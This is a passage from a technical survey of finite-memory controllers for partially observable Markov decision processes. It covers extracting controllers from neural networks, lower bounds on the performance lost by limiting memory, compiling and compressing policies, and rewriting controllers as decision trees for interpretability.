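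For example, suppose two nodes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the noise is 0.2 and 0.5. With τ = 1, the mixture is 0.63 and 0.37. With τ = 0.1, it is 0.996 and 0.004, which is almost a definite choice. Training starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

Lexpop builds the controller by feeding every combination of node and observation through this second network and recording the probabilities of the actions and next nodes. The designer sets the maximum number of nodes directly, whereas with Koul and colleagues' codes, four entries allow 81 nodes and each further entry triples the number. The new layer also allows random moves between nodes and avoids the biased gradient.

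### How well the extracted controllers do

Training took about 23 minutes and extraction took between two and eight. SAYNT, which combines controller search with belief exploration, had 30 minutes. For Lexpop, the table gives averages over the middle half of ten runs. Higher values are better. The network's values are estimates from simulation, while the controllers' values are exact. The numbers in brackets are node counts.

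| Problem | States | SAYNT | Network | Alergia | Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
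| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

On the five largest problems, the controllers from all ten runs beat SAYNT, whichever extraction method Lexpop used. SAYNT relied mainly on an initial memoryless policy for the large models and couldn't improve it in the time available.

On rocks-16, SAYNT clearly did better. Almost all of the gap came from the network itself, which scored only −48.17. Extracting a three-node controller lost just another half a point, so better extraction would hardly have helped. On maze-10, the network seemed to do better than SAYNT, but the extracted controller lost that advantage.

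The Gumbel-softmax controllers matched or outperformed Alergia's on most problems and were always smaller. But Hudák and colleagues set the limit of three nodes in advance, so the results don't show that three is the fewest that would work. The controllers also randomise both their actions and their moves between nodes, and on evade-n17 each node needs entries for about 158,000 observations.

### Many models, and the cost of finite memory

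Lexpop can also look for a controller that works for a whole set of POMDPs. It trains the network on a few of them, extracts a controller, and uses PAYNT to find the POMDP on which this controller does worst. It then adds that POMDP to the training set and repeats the cycle. Each POMDP gets 40 per cent as many simulations as the one added after it, so training focuses on the newest POMDP but still covers the earlier ones.

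The table compares the average worst-case values after an hour with those of the robust gradient method from the section on step-by-step improvement. Higher values are better.

| Problem | States | Models | Gradient method | Lexpop, Alergia | Lexpop, Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
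| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving-obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

The gradient method did better on the two smallest problems and much worse on the largest. Hudák and colleagues had to restrict it to one node on drone-2-6-1 and moving-obstacles because it couldn't finish its first round with more. A one-node controller has no memory, which may explain some of the difference on these two problems.

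Extraction was harder here than with a single POMDP. On avoid-large, the network kept improving during training, but the extracted controllers improved much less. This may be because the second network imitated the first poorly, or because ten nodes, the limit in this test, did not provide enough memory.

To find out, Hudák and colleagues removed the layers that force the memory into nodes and gave the second network an ordinary vector of real numbers instead. On the same POMDPs, its performance now matched the original network's, so the imitation training was good enough and the gap came from the restricted memory. The experiment doesn't show how many nodes would close the gap, or whether any practical number would, because it didn't test finite memories with more than ten nodes.

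### Fidelity and value

A controller extracted from a network can be judged by its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the network's behaviour, or by its value, which is how well it does the task. Hudák and colleagues assess extraction mainly by comparing values, but similar values don't imply similar behaviour.

In the two-state problem from the section on randomised controllers, one controller plays A, B, A, B and so on, and another plays B, A, B, A. Both have the optimal value of 9 but choose different actions at every step. Conversely, in Breakout, a machine that copied every move except one press of the fire button would have almost perfect fidelity but lose a large part of the score.

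Fidelity hardly matters if the designer deploys the controller, because the model checker has evaluated the controller itself and the network was only used to find it. But if the designer deploys the network and uses the controller to explain it, the exact value computed for the controller does not apply to the network. For example, a proof that the controller never enters a trap does not cover histories on which the network acts differently.

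A weaker guarantee is possible if the designer knows how often the network and the controller choose different actions. Suppose both are deterministic and the controller succeeds with a probability of 0.84. If they choose different actions at some point in at most 1 per cent of the network's runs, the network succeeds with a probability of at least 0.83, because they behave identically in all other runs. But the designer has to estimate that 1 per cent by simulation, so the guarantee is no longer exact. It also requires very close agreement. If the network and the controller disagree at each step with an independent probability of 0.001, about 45 per cent of 600-step runs contain a disagreement.

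### Transformers and language-model agents

Extracting a controller from a language model is harder, because most language models are transformers. A transformer computes each step from the text so far instead of carrying a fixed-length vector from step to step, so it has no single memory vector to round or cluster. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes work from 2024 that treats a transformer as a black box, approximates it with a continuous-state automaton, and then converts that automaton into a finite-state one.

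Other researchers start from records of what language-model agents did. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built finite-state machines from twelve public collections of these records, covering tasks such as software repair, web browsing and customer service. The machines had between 7 and 43 nodes and could follow almost every step of runs that weren't used to build them. Scores based on the machines also helped to predict failure. On the collection where this worked best, a failed run had a higher risk score than a successful one about 94 per cent of the time.

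The machine is small because the method creates one node for each type of activity, such as "search" or "edit", plus a starting node. It therefore records only the latest activity. It shows what can come next, but it doesn't contain the task or the content of the messages, so it couldn't take over from the agent. On one set of customer-service tasks, a single machine perfectly fitted the runs of four language models. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and the set-up shape the order of steps more than the model does. Because the same machine fits all four models, a perfect fit also reveals little about how any one of them makes its decisions.

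*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses Alergia, as Lexpop does, but first has a language model sort the agent's actions and the environment's responses into broad categories. Alergia can then create two nodes for the same category if different behaviour tends to follow, so the model can reflect more than the latest step. The paper tests this on a security-testing agent, with 20 runs on each of 12 practice machines. The resulting Markov chains combine the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so a model checker can analyse the recorded behaviour but can't certify what the agent would do in a new situation.

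## How much performance does a limit on memory cost?

On avoid-large, Hudák and colleagues traced the gap between the network and the extracted controllers to the restricted memory. A better way of using the same ten nodes might still have closed part of that gap. The loss that no method can avoid is the difference between the best policy of all and the best controller of a given size. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, write it as

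D(B) = V* − V*(B)

Here V* is the best value with unlimited memory, and V*(B) is the best value with B bits, or 2ᴮ nodes. If D(3) = 0, for example, eight nodes are enough for optimal behaviour.

Their broad definition of a controller allows randomness everywhere and lets a node follow different rules at different time steps, which is why a single node would be enough for the two-state problem. If even these controllers must lose a certain amount of performance, ordinary ones must lose at least as much.

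### Some finite controller is always close

When later rewards count for less, D(B) shrinks to zero as B grows. Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. Everything after the first T steps is then worth at most

0.95ᵀ ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 · 0.95ᵀ

For T = 104, this is just under 0.1, so a controller can copy the best policy for 104 steps, act arbitrarily afterwards, and lose less than 0.1 out of a possible 20.

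But this controller may be enormous. With two possible observations, a plan for 104 steps is a tree with 2¹⁰⁴ − 1 nodes, or about 2 × 10³¹. A controller with three nodes might perform just as well, but we can't tell that from this argument.

This argument also fails for safety, because a late accident counts as much as an early one. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore use a different argument to show that a finite controller can beat any safety threshold that some policy beats. Their controller follows such a policy for a fixed number of steps, d. If it has then reached a belief from which it can stay safe with certainty, it switches to a finite controller that does so.

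The proof assumes that every run that stays safe forever eventually reaches such a belief, which isn't always true. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault with probability ½, and a faulty machine breaks down with probability ½ at each step. After ten steps without a breakdown, the probability of a fault is about one in a thousand, but it never reaches zero. The proof is easy to repair, because on runs that stay safe the belief gets arbitrarily close to one that allows certain safety, and treating it as that belief adds as little risk as desired. The theorem needs a strict threshold because switching after finitely many steps can always add a little risk. The theorem puts no limit on d, so this controller may be enormous too.

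Finite memory isn't always enough when the requirement is exact. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013) considers tasks where each reward is between 0 and 1 and the long-run average must be 1 with probability 1. An algorithm can decide whether a finite controller can achieve this, though it may take exponential time, but no algorithm can decide whether a policy with infinite memory can. Some tasks must therefore require infinite memory, because otherwise the first algorithm would answer both questions. Platzman's coin game is one such task. When the required average is below 1, even the question about finite controllers is undecidable.

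### When forgetting must cost something

To prove that a small memory is too small, one has to rule out every controller of that size. Kutay and colleagues do this with what they call a decision witness. They pick a time step t and N groups of beliefs, such that each group requires a different action and any other action loses at least η. Whenever the agent is in one of these groups, it can avoid the loss only if its node and the current observation together identify the group. They prove that every controller with B bits loses at least

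βᵗ · η · P · (H − I − 1) ÷ log₂ N

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The terms are:

- βᵗ, the discount at step t;
- η, the action gap, which is the smallest loss from a wrong action;
- P, the probability that the agent is in one of the groups at step t;
- H, the uncertainty in bits about which group it is, given the current observation;
- I, the largest part of this uncertainty that any summary of the history with 2ᴮ possible values can remove.

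The last factor in the formula measures the remaining ambiguity. If the observation alone identifies the group, H is zero and the agent doesn't need memory. If there are 16 equally likely groups and the observation gives no information about them, H is 4. With one bit of memory, I is 1 and the last factor is (4 − 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = ½, so the controller loses at least half of η on average each time.

The true figure is higher than the general formula gives. A controller with two nodes can output at most two of the 16 groups, so it is wrong at least 14 times out of 16. The formula is weaker because it relies on Fano's inequality, which relates uncertainty to errors for any distribution and is loose by up to one bit.

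That lost bit matters a lot for small problems. The general formula is positive only if there are more than twice as many groups as nodes, and there can't be more groups than actions, since each group needs its own action. The 11 problems in the paper's experiments have at most six actions, and the controllers have at least four nodes, so the formula gives a lower bound of zero for all 11. The problems may still need more memory than the controllers have, because the theorem applies to one moment at a time and allows any summary of the history, while a real controller has to build each summary from the previous one.

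Kutay and colleagues also apply the formula to a controller that must infer from noisy bits which of K hidden sources is active. The bound is positive only if K is more than four times the number of nodes and after more than 300 observations, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the guaranteed loss is practically zero.

### A robot on a ring

For one problem, Kutay and colleagues replace Fano's inequality with a simple count and obtain D(B) exactly. A robot moves at random around a ring of K positions, and at every step the controller must output the robot's position, with a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The first observation gives the exact position. After that, a beacon gives it with probability q, and otherwise the observation shows only how far the robot has just moved.

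A controller with unlimited memory is always right, since it can add each move to the last known position. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

A small controller is also right whenever it sees a beacon. At other times, all K positions are equally likely from its point of view before it uses its memory. For any given move, a controller with 2ᴮ nodes can give at most 2ᴮ different answers, so it is right with probability at most 2ᴮ/K. Each step after the first therefore costs at least (1 − q)(1 − 2ᴮ/K) on average. The discount weights of these steps add up to β/(1 − β), which gives

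D(B) = β(1 − q) ÷ (1 − β) · (1 − 2ᴮ/K)

This is exact if K is a multiple of 2ᴮ, because some controller then achieves it. With one bit, the controller remembers whether the position is even or odd, which changes only when the robot makes an odd move. Remembering which half of the ring the robot is in would also take one bit, but would work less well, because the controller often couldn't tell whether a move had crossed the border and so couldn't keep its memory up to date.

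The table gives the results for K = 16 and q = 0.2.

| Bits | Nodes | What the controller remembers | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | nothing | 6.75 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 2 | even or odd | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 4 | remainder after dividing by 4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 8 | remainder after dividing by 8 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 16 | exact position | 0 | 10 |

Each additional bit of memory recovers twice as much performance as the one before, so the fourth bit recovers more than the first three combined. A designer who tried only controllers with one, two and four nodes might conclude that memory hardly helps and never try larger ones.

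In other problems, a controller with a few nodes achieves almost all of the possible performance. *How Memory Architecture Affects Learning In A Simple POMDP* considers an agent that has to find out by trial and error which of two options is better. It reports the known result that, under the best policy, the probability of playing the worse option falls exponentially with the number of memory states. The value of one more node therefore depends on the task, and a designer can't infer it from the nodes already added.

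Small changes to a problem can also prevent an exact answer like the one for the ring. If a tenth of the readings are blank, the formulas of Kutay and colleagues only narrow the loss with three bits to between about 2.4 and 5.0.

### What to keep in a small memory

The simplest use of a small memory is to store the last few observations, which can work well. According to *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026), research from 2022 showed that finite-memory policies can be close to optimal even if they approximate the belief well only on typical runs, not on every possible sequence of observations.

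But a window drops old information even when that information still matters. In an example by Kutay and colleagues, a data packet has a hidden label, 0 or 1, and the controller has to guess the label at every step. At each step it gets a noisy reading of the label and can see how old the packet is. New packets arrive at random times, at most seven steps apart.

The best guess depends only on the packet's age and on how many of its readings were 1. A controller with eight nodes can keep this count and is optimal. A window that stores the last three readings also takes three bits, but it can't distinguish 0000001 from 1110001, because their last four readings, including the current one, are the same. The best guess is 0 after the first and 1 after the second.

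Kutay and colleagues designed a method called RECAP to choose what to remember. Each node stands for one representative belief about the state, before the next observation arrives. At each step the controller:

1. corrects the stored belief using the new observation;
2. asks a planner for the best action at the corrected belief;
3. predicts the belief after that action;
4. moves to the node whose belief is closest to the prediction.

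There are finitely many nodes and observations, so a program can work out all of these steps in advance and store them in a table. Each node has a meaning, unlike the nodes of many other controllers.

The difficulty is choosing the representative beliefs. Suppose feeding the baby is better if the probability of hunger is above one third, and the stored beliefs are 0.2 and 0.7. A belief of 0.4 is closer to 0.2, so the caregiver would ignore a baby it should feed. Half of the score RECAP gives each set of beliefs therefore depends on the reward lost through such mistakes. The other half depends on how close the stored beliefs are to those that occur in simulations, and on how well they still fit one step later. RECAP starts with beliefs that are far apart, picked from 256 simulated ones, and swaps them one at a time as long as the score improves.

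In the experiments, RECAP and six other methods used the same planner and the same number of nodes. One of the six stored a window of recent observations, and the other five chose representative beliefs in different ways. The table gives average rewards over 3,000 simulated runs. "Full belief" is the same planner with unlimited memory.

| Problem | Bits | RECAP | Best other choice of beliefs | Window | Full belief |
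|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paint | 2 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| marking | 2 | 2.73 | 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| saci_s12 | 2 | 14.65 | 14.65 | −4.22 | 14.65 |
| line4_2goals | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| shuttle | 3 | 32.94 | 28.23 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
| network | 3 | 272.62 | 275.60 | −108.57 | 290.10 |
| 1d_noisy | 3 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| query_s2 | 3 | 355.80 | 355.43 | 247.24 | 356.43 |
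| mini_hall2 | 4 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.19 | 2.72 |
| 4x4 | 4 | 3.71 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| 4x5x2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

On eight of the 11 problems, RECAP came within 1 per cent of the planner with unlimited memory. On shuttle, where a spacecraft has to dock and several places look alike, a controller with eight nodes matched that planner. RECAP's lead over the other methods was largest on shuttle, 4x4 and 4x5x2, whose observations reveal little about the agent's position. RECAP's small deficit on network may be due to chance, because rewards varied greatly from run to run.

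These results are measurements without a guarantee. Kutay and colleagues prove an upper limit on RECAP's loss, but with their settings it applies only to discount factors below about 0.01.

### Too little memory or a poor search?

The table doesn't show what the memory limit itself cost. The shortfall of any particular controller has two parts:

V* − V(controller) = D(B) + [ V*(B) − V(controller) ]

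The first part of the loss comes from the memory limit itself. The second comes from failing to find the best controller of that size, and a better search could remove it. Most experiments measure only the sum of the two.

Lusena and colleagues could separate the two parts because they also ran an exhaustive search for each memory size. In a maze designed by Andrew McCallum, the best value is 7.63 with one node and 11.27 with two or more. Having no memory therefore reduces the best value by 3.64, about a third of the optimum, while a limit of two nodes doesn't reduce it at all. Yet with two nodes, their local search found the optimum in only 34 of 100 runs, and the other 66 fell short for reasons unrelated to the memory limit.

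Spare nodes raised the local search's success rate to 57 per cent with three nodes and 63 per cent with four. Lusena and colleagues describe this effect as consistent across all their problems and all three search methods, but their figures include exceptions. On the same maze, their genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate controllers, succeeded in 36 per cent of runs with two nodes and 32 per cent with four.

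The RECAP results contain similar cases. On 1d_noisy, another method matched the unlimited-memory planner with eight nodes, the same number RECAP used, so the size of the memory did not cause RECAP's shortfall. On 4x5x2, RECAP achieved only 0.60 out of 2.08 with 16 nodes, and the entire gap comes from how it uses them, since smaller controllers do much better. *Controller Compilation and Compression for Resource Constrained Applications* (Grześ, Poupart and Hoey, 2013) had already reported a score of 2.08 with ten nodes, and PAYNT's four-node controller, mentioned in the section on learning from existing policies, earns 2.02.

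### Compiling and compressing good policies

Grześ and colleagues wanted controllers for a phone app that helps people with dementia find their way, because updating a belief at every step would drain the battery. They computed a good policy with a point-based solver, either SARSOP or GapMin, then compiled it into a controller.

One method creates a node for each of the solver's value vectors. Each vector comes with a belief at which it is the best choice. For every observation, the method updates this belief and links the node to the one whose vector is best at the updated belief. The controller takes the same first two actions as the original policy, but its later actions may differ, and it may perform better or worse as a result.

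The other method works with any policy. It simulates the policy to a chosen depth, writes the result as a tree, and merges branches that prescribe the same actions for as far as both go. For Tiger, a 31-node tree shrinks to a five-node controller, with three nodes for listening and one for opening each door. The controller agrees with the original policy up to the chosen depth, and increasing that depth brings it closer to an exact copy.

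A final step, borrowed from Hansen's algorithm, compresses the controller by replacing any node with another whose value is at least as high in every state. On 4x5x2, this reduced a controller from 17 nodes to 10 and raised its value from 1.85 to 2.08.

Compilation made some policies more than a thousand times smaller. For an elevator-control problem, SARSOP produced 78,035 value vectors with a guaranteed value of −44.32, and the compiled controller had 20 nodes and a value of −44.41.

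Grześ and colleagues compared the compiled controllers with those from four methods that search for a controller directly. The table shows some of the smaller controllers these methods found. The last column gives an upper limit that the solvers also compute for V*. Higher values are better.

| Problem | Compiled controller | Smaller controller | Upper limit on V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.641 (10 nodes) | 0.636 (2 nodes) | 0.642 |
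| Phone app (lacasa4) | 290.8 (87 nodes) | 290.2 (3 nodes) | 292.6 |
| Underwater navigation | 745.3 (52 nodes) | 749.9 (5 nodes) | 753.8 |
| Machine maintenance | 63.02 (11 nodes) | 62.6 (6 nodes) | 66.32 |
| Tag | −6.04 (91 nodes) | −6.81 (9 nodes) | −3.42 |
| RockSample | 21.58 (204 nodes) | 11.9 (10 nodes) | 24.22 |

A good small controller puts an upper bound on the performance lost by limiting memory. On the underwater problem, no policy can be worth more than 753.8, and a five-node controller achieves 749.9, so limiting memory to five nodes loses at most 3.9, or about 0.5 per cent. By the same reasoning, the loss is at most about 1 per cent with two nodes on Baseball, and less than 1 per cent with three nodes in the phone app.

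The five-node controller on the underwater problem beats the 52-node one because of how the two were made. The larger controller was compiled from a SARSOP policy that was itself not the best, with a guaranteed value of 742.7, while expectation-maximisation produced the smaller one by searching for a controller directly. The extra nodes don't explain the difference, since they could go unused.

A small controller that performs poorly is much weaker evidence, because a better one of the same size may exist. On RockSample, a controller with 204 nodes has a value of 21.58, one with ten nodes has 11.9, and one with five has 7.35. But the ten-node controller is only the best that branch and bound had found when it reached its 24-hour limit, and the five-node controller comes from bounded policy iteration, which often gets stuck. Together with the upper limit, these results show only that restricting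 the controller to ten nodes lowers the value by at most about 12.3.

Such figures can be misleading. On a problem called chainOfChains3, where every observation is the same, branch and bound found a ten-node controller with the optimal value of 157 in less than two seconds. With the same number of nodes, bounded policy iteration averaged 25.7, expectation-maximisation 0.17 and the nonlinear programme of Amato and colleagues 0. Since ten nodes are enough to reach the optimal value, all of these losses are due to the search rather than the limit on memory.

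A designer needs a completed search or a proof such as the one for the robot on the ring to show that a small memory lowers performance. On 4x5x2, branch and bound finished searching the five-node deterministic Moore controllers. The best has a value of 2.02, so for controllers of this kind the limit reduces the value by 0.06, or about 3 per cent.

### Adding memory only where it pays

Each extra node also enlarges the model that a program has to search. In one example from *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), the model grows from about 6,000 states and a few hundred observations without memory to 288,000 states and thousands of observations with the largest memory considered. A designer with limited computing time may therefore get a better result by allowing fewer nodes.

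In *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs*, Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues (2020) start with the simplest policies, which use neither memory nor randomisation, and strengthen them only as far as necessary. They find these policies by mixed-integer linear programming, which solves linear problems where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. To strengthen the policies, they allow a restricted form of randomisation, or modify the POMDP before the search so that the policy can use some memory. Their method can also require the policy to meet any number of specifications at once, such as a limit on cost and a minimum probability of success.

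In a later version, *Strong Simple Policies for POMDPs* (2024), Winterer and colleagues report that their policies are smaller, more robust and easier for an engineer to implement than those of leading POMDP solvers.

In *POMDP Controllers With Optimal Budget* (2022), Jip Spel, Svenja Stein and Joost-Pieter Katoen take the controller's nodes and links as given and look for almost optimal probabilities. According to RWTH Aachen's *Paper at QEST 2022*, the method minimises the expected total of a quantity, such as time or fuel, used on the way to a target. The "budget" in the title refers to this total, not to memory. If the probabilities are close to the best for the given nodes and links, little of the remaining shortfall in performance can be due to the search, so a designer who wants better performance has to change the memory.

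## Does a small number of nodes make a controller understandable?

The comparisons so far have mostly measured a controller's simplicity by its number of nodes. Randour objects that this number depends on how the policy is written down. One single-node controller can be far harder to explain than another, and a behaviour that can be described in one short sentence can need a thousand nodes. Other representations, such as decision trees, solve part of this problem. Only experiments with people can show whether these representations make a controller easier to understand, and most experiments so far have tested other things.

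### What the node count leaves out

The optimal controller for the four-cell grid has one node and two instructions, "right on b" and "down on y". One controller that Azeem and colleagues examined, for a network problem, also has one node, but its action table has 4,896 rows. The two are equally simple by node count. According to Randour, this is because theorists usually treat the action rule as a lookup table and largely ignore its internal structure.

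The full table for a three-node controller that Hudák and colleagues extracted for evade-n17 can have some 474,000 entries, because the problem has about 158,000 observations. Each entry gives probabilities for up to seven actions and three next nodes, which takes up to eight independent numbers. Reading one entry per second without stopping would take five and a half days.

The node count can also make a policy look harder to understand than it is. In an example from Randour, an agent gains energy by waiting in one place and uses it on a trip to another. It has to repeat the trip forever without letting its energy fall below zero, so it must wait N steps before each trip. A finite-state controller needs N + 1 nodes for this, because it has no other way to count. For N = 1,000, the graph has 1,001 nodes, but an engineer could implement the policy with a simple counter. The section on learning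 from existing policies describes a similar case, in which a robot has to go right 50 times and then down.

The number of table entries isn't a reliable measure either. Randour describes an agent that has to reach the centre of a square grid and can see its coordinates. If each coordinate runs from −100 to 100, a table needs more than 40,000 entries, but four tests are enough for a grid of any size: if x is negative, go right; if x is positive, go left; if y is negative, go up; if y is positive, go down.

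### Replacing the tables with decision trees

Azeem and colleagues apply this idea to controllers with memory. They keep the nodes but replace the two tables in each node with decision trees. One tree chooses the action and the other chooses the next node. The method works as follows:

1. For each node, list every row of the action table as an example, with the observation as input and the action as the correct answer. Do the same for the transition table, where the input may include both the current and the next observation.
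2. If all examples in a list have the same answer, make a leaf with that answer.
3. Otherwise, find the yes-or-no test that best separates the answers, split the list in two, and treat each part in the same way.

Trees in machine learning usually tolerate some errors so that they work well on new data. These trees keep splitting until they get every example right, so the controller behaves exactly as before and keeps its value.

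The algorithm measures how mixed the answers in a list are by their entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the share of examples with a given answer. The mouse-and-cheese maze is small enough to follow. The controller's first node has four action rows. The table below leaves out three other variables.

| Can go down | Can go left | Can go right | Can go up | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | enter the maze |
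| yes | no | no | yes | up |
| no | yes | yes | no | left |
| yes | yes | no | no | left |

The entropy of the four rows is 1.5. Testing whether the mouse can go left puts the two "left" rows in one group, with entropy 0, and the other two in a second group, with entropy 1. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.5. Testing whether the mouse can go up would give a weighted average of 0.69, so the algorithm tests for left first. The paper's formula leaves out the weights, but the weighted averages produce the published tree. Testing whether the mouse can go down then separates the remaining two rows.

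Under the finished tree, the mouse goes left if it can. Otherwise it goes up if it can go *down*, and enters the maze if it can't. This is correct because the controller uses this rule only in cells that are open both above and below, but being able to go down is an odd reason for going up. Azeem and colleagues point out that no tree in this controller tests whether the mouse can go up, and conclude that this variable plays no role in its decisions. A more cautious reading is that the variable is redundant, since the algorithm could have used it for the second test with the same result. A reader who takes the tests in a tree as the reasons for an action may therefore be misled.

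### How much smaller the trees are

Azeem and colleagues first tried the method on 11 controllers for tasks in which the agent must reach its goal with probability 1. On average, the transition trees had 13.5 times fewer nodes than the tables had rows, and the action trees had 1.7 times fewer. The table shows six of the controllers. The numbers after some names are the settings of those problems.

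| Problem | Controller nodes | Action rows | Action trees | Transition rows | Transition trees | Transition trees with skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (6) | 7 | 22 | 9 | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuel (6,8) | 5 | 50 | 39 | 555 | 45 | 45 |
| Rocks (4) | 52 | 627 | 740 | 22,634 | 3,578 | 1,968 |
| Avoid (6,3) | 9 | 447 | 209 | 121,837 | 1,381 | 945 |
| Intercept (7,2) | 5 | 554 | 255 | 189,017 | 11,421 | 14,157 |
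| Evade (6,2) | 31 | 908 | 613 | 296,100 | 14,003 | 8,607 |

These figures support Randour's objection. The controllers for Refuel and Intercept both have five nodes, but the transition trees for Intercept are about 250 times larger. The controller for Obstacle has more nodes than either, yet it is by far the simplest. The trees for Evade are 21 times smaller than the tables, but they still have 14,003 tree nodes, which is too many for a person to read.

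A tree can also have more nodes than the table has rows, as the action trees for Rocks do. A tree with one leaf for every row has almost twice as many nodes as rows. But a row lists the value of every variable, while a tree node contains only one test or one answer, so a tree with as many nodes as the table has rows may be quicker to read.

On a second set of 29 controllers, most of them learned from Storm's policies with L*, the average reductions were 5.54 times for transitions and 1.66 times for actions. Three one-node controllers raise the transition average, which is about 3.8 without them. They never switch nodes, so their transition tables, one of which has 4,912 rows, carry no information and shrink to a single leaf. The action table of the one-node network controller also shrank, from 4,896 rows to a tree with 429 nodes.

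Building the trees takes little time compared with computing the controllers. For the first set, computing the controllers took 94 minutes in total and building the trees took less than six.

### Skip transitions

For the first set of problems, Azeem and colleagues could simplify the transitions further because the solver builds these controllers backwards from the goal. The first node contains a policy that reaches the goal from some observations. The second node's policy reaches either the goal or an observation from which the first node can take over, and so on. A node added late can therefore switch to any of the earlier nodes, depending on what the agent sees. In a controller with ten nodes, the transition trees may together have to distinguish 45 such destinations.

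A skip transition replaces the direct jump with a series of one-node steps. To get from node 9 to node 2, the controller moves to node 8 without taking an action, then to node 7, and so on until it reaches a node that has an action for the current observation. Each node now has only two possible successors, itself and the one before it, which reduces the number of destinations from 45 to 18. Azeem and colleagues prove that the policy stays the same.

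Skips raised the average reduction from 13.5 to 16.37 times for transitions and from 1.7 to 1.87 times for actions. The transition trees shrank by almost 40 per cent on Evade (6,2) but grew by about a quarter on Intercept (7,2). Skips also make some decisions longer to trace, so the smaller representation is not necessarily easier to follow. To find out what happens after the jump from node 9 to node 2, a reader has to go through seven nodes instead of one.

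### Clear rules, unclear behaviour

The refuelling problem shows how far trees can help. A rover has to cross a six-by-six grid from one corner to the opposite corner while avoiding a dangerous cell near the goal. It doesn't know its position, but it can see which directions are open, roughly how much fuel it has, and whether it is at a refuelling station. It starts with eight units of fuel and uses one per move. The ground is slippery, so a move sometimes takes it two cells.

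The controller has 50 rows for actions and 555 for transitions when written as tables, and 39 and 45 nodes when written as trees. Azeem and colleagues could read the first node's rules directly from the trees: move south, then east, then north until there is a wall, then west until there is a wall, and refuel whenever possible. They still had to work out by hand that these rules mean going in circles. The tables were too large and had too little structure for them to get even this far.

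Saying that the rover is "going in circles" doesn't explain why it does so. The next refuelling station is two cells south and two cells east of the start, and the rover makes only one move in each direction before it turns back. It reaches the station only if it slips on both moves. Otherwise, it returns to the corner, refuels and tries again. A lap takes at most five moves, so the rover never runs out of fuel. Once the rover has refuelled at the second station, the controller switches to another node, and the rover goes south to the edge of the grid and then east to the goal.

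This explanation depends on the slippery ground and the position of the station, which are part of the POMDP, not the controller. Someone who doesn't know the environment can't find the explanation in the trees, however small they are.

In the obstacle problem, the trees add almost nothing. The robot sees only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit, so most nodes contain a single instruction, such as "go west", and serve to count steps. One sentence explains the policy better than either the graph or the trees: the robot goes one step south, three west, three south, and then east until it reaches the exit.

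Azeem and colleagues also tried the method on a four-node controller for treating heart disease. The first tree recommends an electrocardiogram, followed by further tests or medication depending on the result. It allows an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. A doctor could check these rules. Later, however, the controller chooses between treatments at random. Azeem and colleagues conclude that a doctor's judgement is needed at these points, but they also suggest that a higher probability for one treatment hints that it is the better choice. That is doubtful, because the random choices come from the fallback Storm uses where it has stopped exploring.

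### Trading some value for a smaller tree

An exact tree has to cover every rare case, and rare cases can take up most of its nodes. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, present a program that may leave some of them out. The user sets a maximum loss ε, and the program looks for a small tree T with

| V(T) − V* | ≤ ε

where both values are measured from the initial state. The program is for fully observed problems, in which a policy usually needs no memory. It works in three stages.

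**Removing decisions that don't matter.** The model checker Storm computes an optimal policy. Where possible, the program then keeps several good actions for a state, so that more states can share a leaf. It drops states that the policy never visits, states where every action is equally good, and states from which the best and worst probabilities of success differ by less than ε. The losses from this last group don't add up over a run, because the difference at the first such state already covers everything that can happen afterwards.

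The algorithm that learns the tree is much like the one for controllers, but it can give more weight to states where a mistake would be serious. It may also stop splitting a group before all its answers agree, and use the answer with the most weight.

To prune the tree, the program takes each test that leads to two leaves, tries replacing it with a single leaf, and has Storm compute the value of the result. It keeps the replacement that worsens the value least and repeats this until any further cut would lose more than ε.

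If the learned tree loses too much, the program learns a new one with less aggressive settings. In the worst case, it ends up with a precise tree.

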